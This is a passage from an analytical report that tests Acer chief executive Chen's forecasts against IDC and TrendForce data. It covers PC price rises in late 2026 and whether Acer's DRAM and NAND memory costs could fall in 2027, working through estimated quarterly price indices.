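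IDC's record is a reason to treat that date with caution. In March 2026 it cut its shipment forecast for the year from a 2.4% decline to an 11.3% decline (Ubrani and Reith, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3% as Memory Shortages*, 2026). In June it expected average prices to rise by 17% in 2026 and did not expect the memory shortage to ease before the end of 2027 (IDC, *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027*, 2026). By July it expected the shortage to ease in early 2028, and by December it had moved that to the second half of 2028. IDC has repeatedly been too optimistic, which doesn't help Chen, but it has changed its date twice in six months and could change it again.

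Gangwar reports that IDC also advises people to buy now. This is sensible if IDC's forecast is right, but it also suits PC makers and shops that have too much stock, and IDC sells research to technology companies.

### Whether prices rose by 5% to 20% in the fourth quarter

Prices did keep rising, but the market average probably rose by an amount near the bottom of Chen's range, or slightly below it.

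IDC's 34.8% can't settle this directly, because it measures the change over a year and Chen was talking about one quarter. IDC also published it with about four weeks of the quarter left, so it is partly a forecast, but it still narrows the possibilities. If prices were level at 100 through 2025 and rose by equal steps through 2026, a fourth quarter at 135 and a yearly average of 128 would mean a rise of about 4% in the last quarter. A 5% rise would also fit if the earlier increases were a little uneven. A 20% rise would mean that the average PC cost only about 112 in the third quarter. Prices would then have had to fall steeply in the middle of the year, but IDC was describing price increases at that time.

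Some models may well have gone up by 20%. The average price of a Windows laptop in North America was 60.5% higher than a year earlier, so increases varied a lot between markets. Holiday promotions would also have lowered the average while the cost of new machines was rising.

### Acer's claim about its memory costs in 2027

Chen said Acer's average memory cost might fall in 2027. If he meant the average price Acer pays over each year, a fall looks very unlikely for DRAM.

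Published price changes are enough to build a rough quarterly index, with the first quarter of 2026 set at 100. TechSpot reports an IDC estimate that average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter. For later quarters, the table uses the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges for conventional DRAM contract prices.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 147 | 170 | 191 | 152 |
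| 2027 | 205 | 217 | 222 | 228 | 218 |

On these figures, DRAM would cost 43% more on average in 2027. The 47% rise covers all DRAM and may overstate the rise for PC makers, but if prices had risen only 20% in that quarter, the 2027 average would still be 38% higher. With the lowest rise in each of TrendForce's ranges for 2027, the gap in the table would be 35%.

For Chen to be right, DRAM would have to get about 9% cheaper in every quarter of 2027 and end the year 31% below its level at the end of 2026. The drop would have to be even steeper on his own timetable, because he expected parts to ease only around the middle of the year. If the price stayed at 191 until June, it would have to fall by 41% in the third quarter and stay at that level. The 5–10% discount that SemiAnalysis estimates for CXMT's memory would be far smaller than the reduction needed.

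Acer's stock of cheap memory makes the comparison harder still. If Acer always used memory it had bought one quarter earlier, its costs for 2026 would include the low prices of late 2025. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by about 65% in the first quarter of 2026, and with that one-quarter lag, Acer's average memory cost would be about 75% higher in 2027 than in 2026.

The claim is more plausible for SSDs. IDC estimates that NAND prices rose 63% in the second quarter of 2026. Combined with SK Hynix's increase of about 25% in the third quarter and the midpoint of TrendForce's forecast for the fourth, that puts the average price for 2026 23% below the fourth-quarter price. If NAND prices fell 5% in the first quarter of 2027, they would then have to fall about 14% in each of the next three quarters for the 2027 average to be lower than the 2026 average. Spot prices fell more than 20% in autumn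 2026, so contract prices could conceivably fall by 14% a quarter in a bad glut.

By contrast, Parkhill forecast in August that HP's input costs would keep rising in the financial year to October 2027, though more slowly than before (Alspach, 2026, *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*). She said the same about memory and storage in November. HP is a bigger customer than Acer, so Acer seems unlikely to get a much better deal.

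Chen has been too hopeful about this before. In late 2025, he and the co-chief executive of Asus hoped memory prices might stabilise before the end of 2026, and Chen was already counting on Chinese capacity to help, according to PC Gamer's *Acer and Asus will also pass on surging memory costs*. DRAM contract prices were still rising in November 2026.

If Chen was comparing year-end stock instead, TrendForce's forecast still contradicts him, because the firm expects DRAM prices to end 2027 higher than they began. He could also have meant the cost of the memory in each PC. Acer could then offset a 43% rise in DRAM prices by fitting about 30% less memory in the average machine. For example, three in five of its laptops could go from 16 gigabytes to 8 while the rest stayed at 16. About half of its channel customers were already choosing lower specifications in September, so this is probably the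 easiest way for Chen's prediction to come true.
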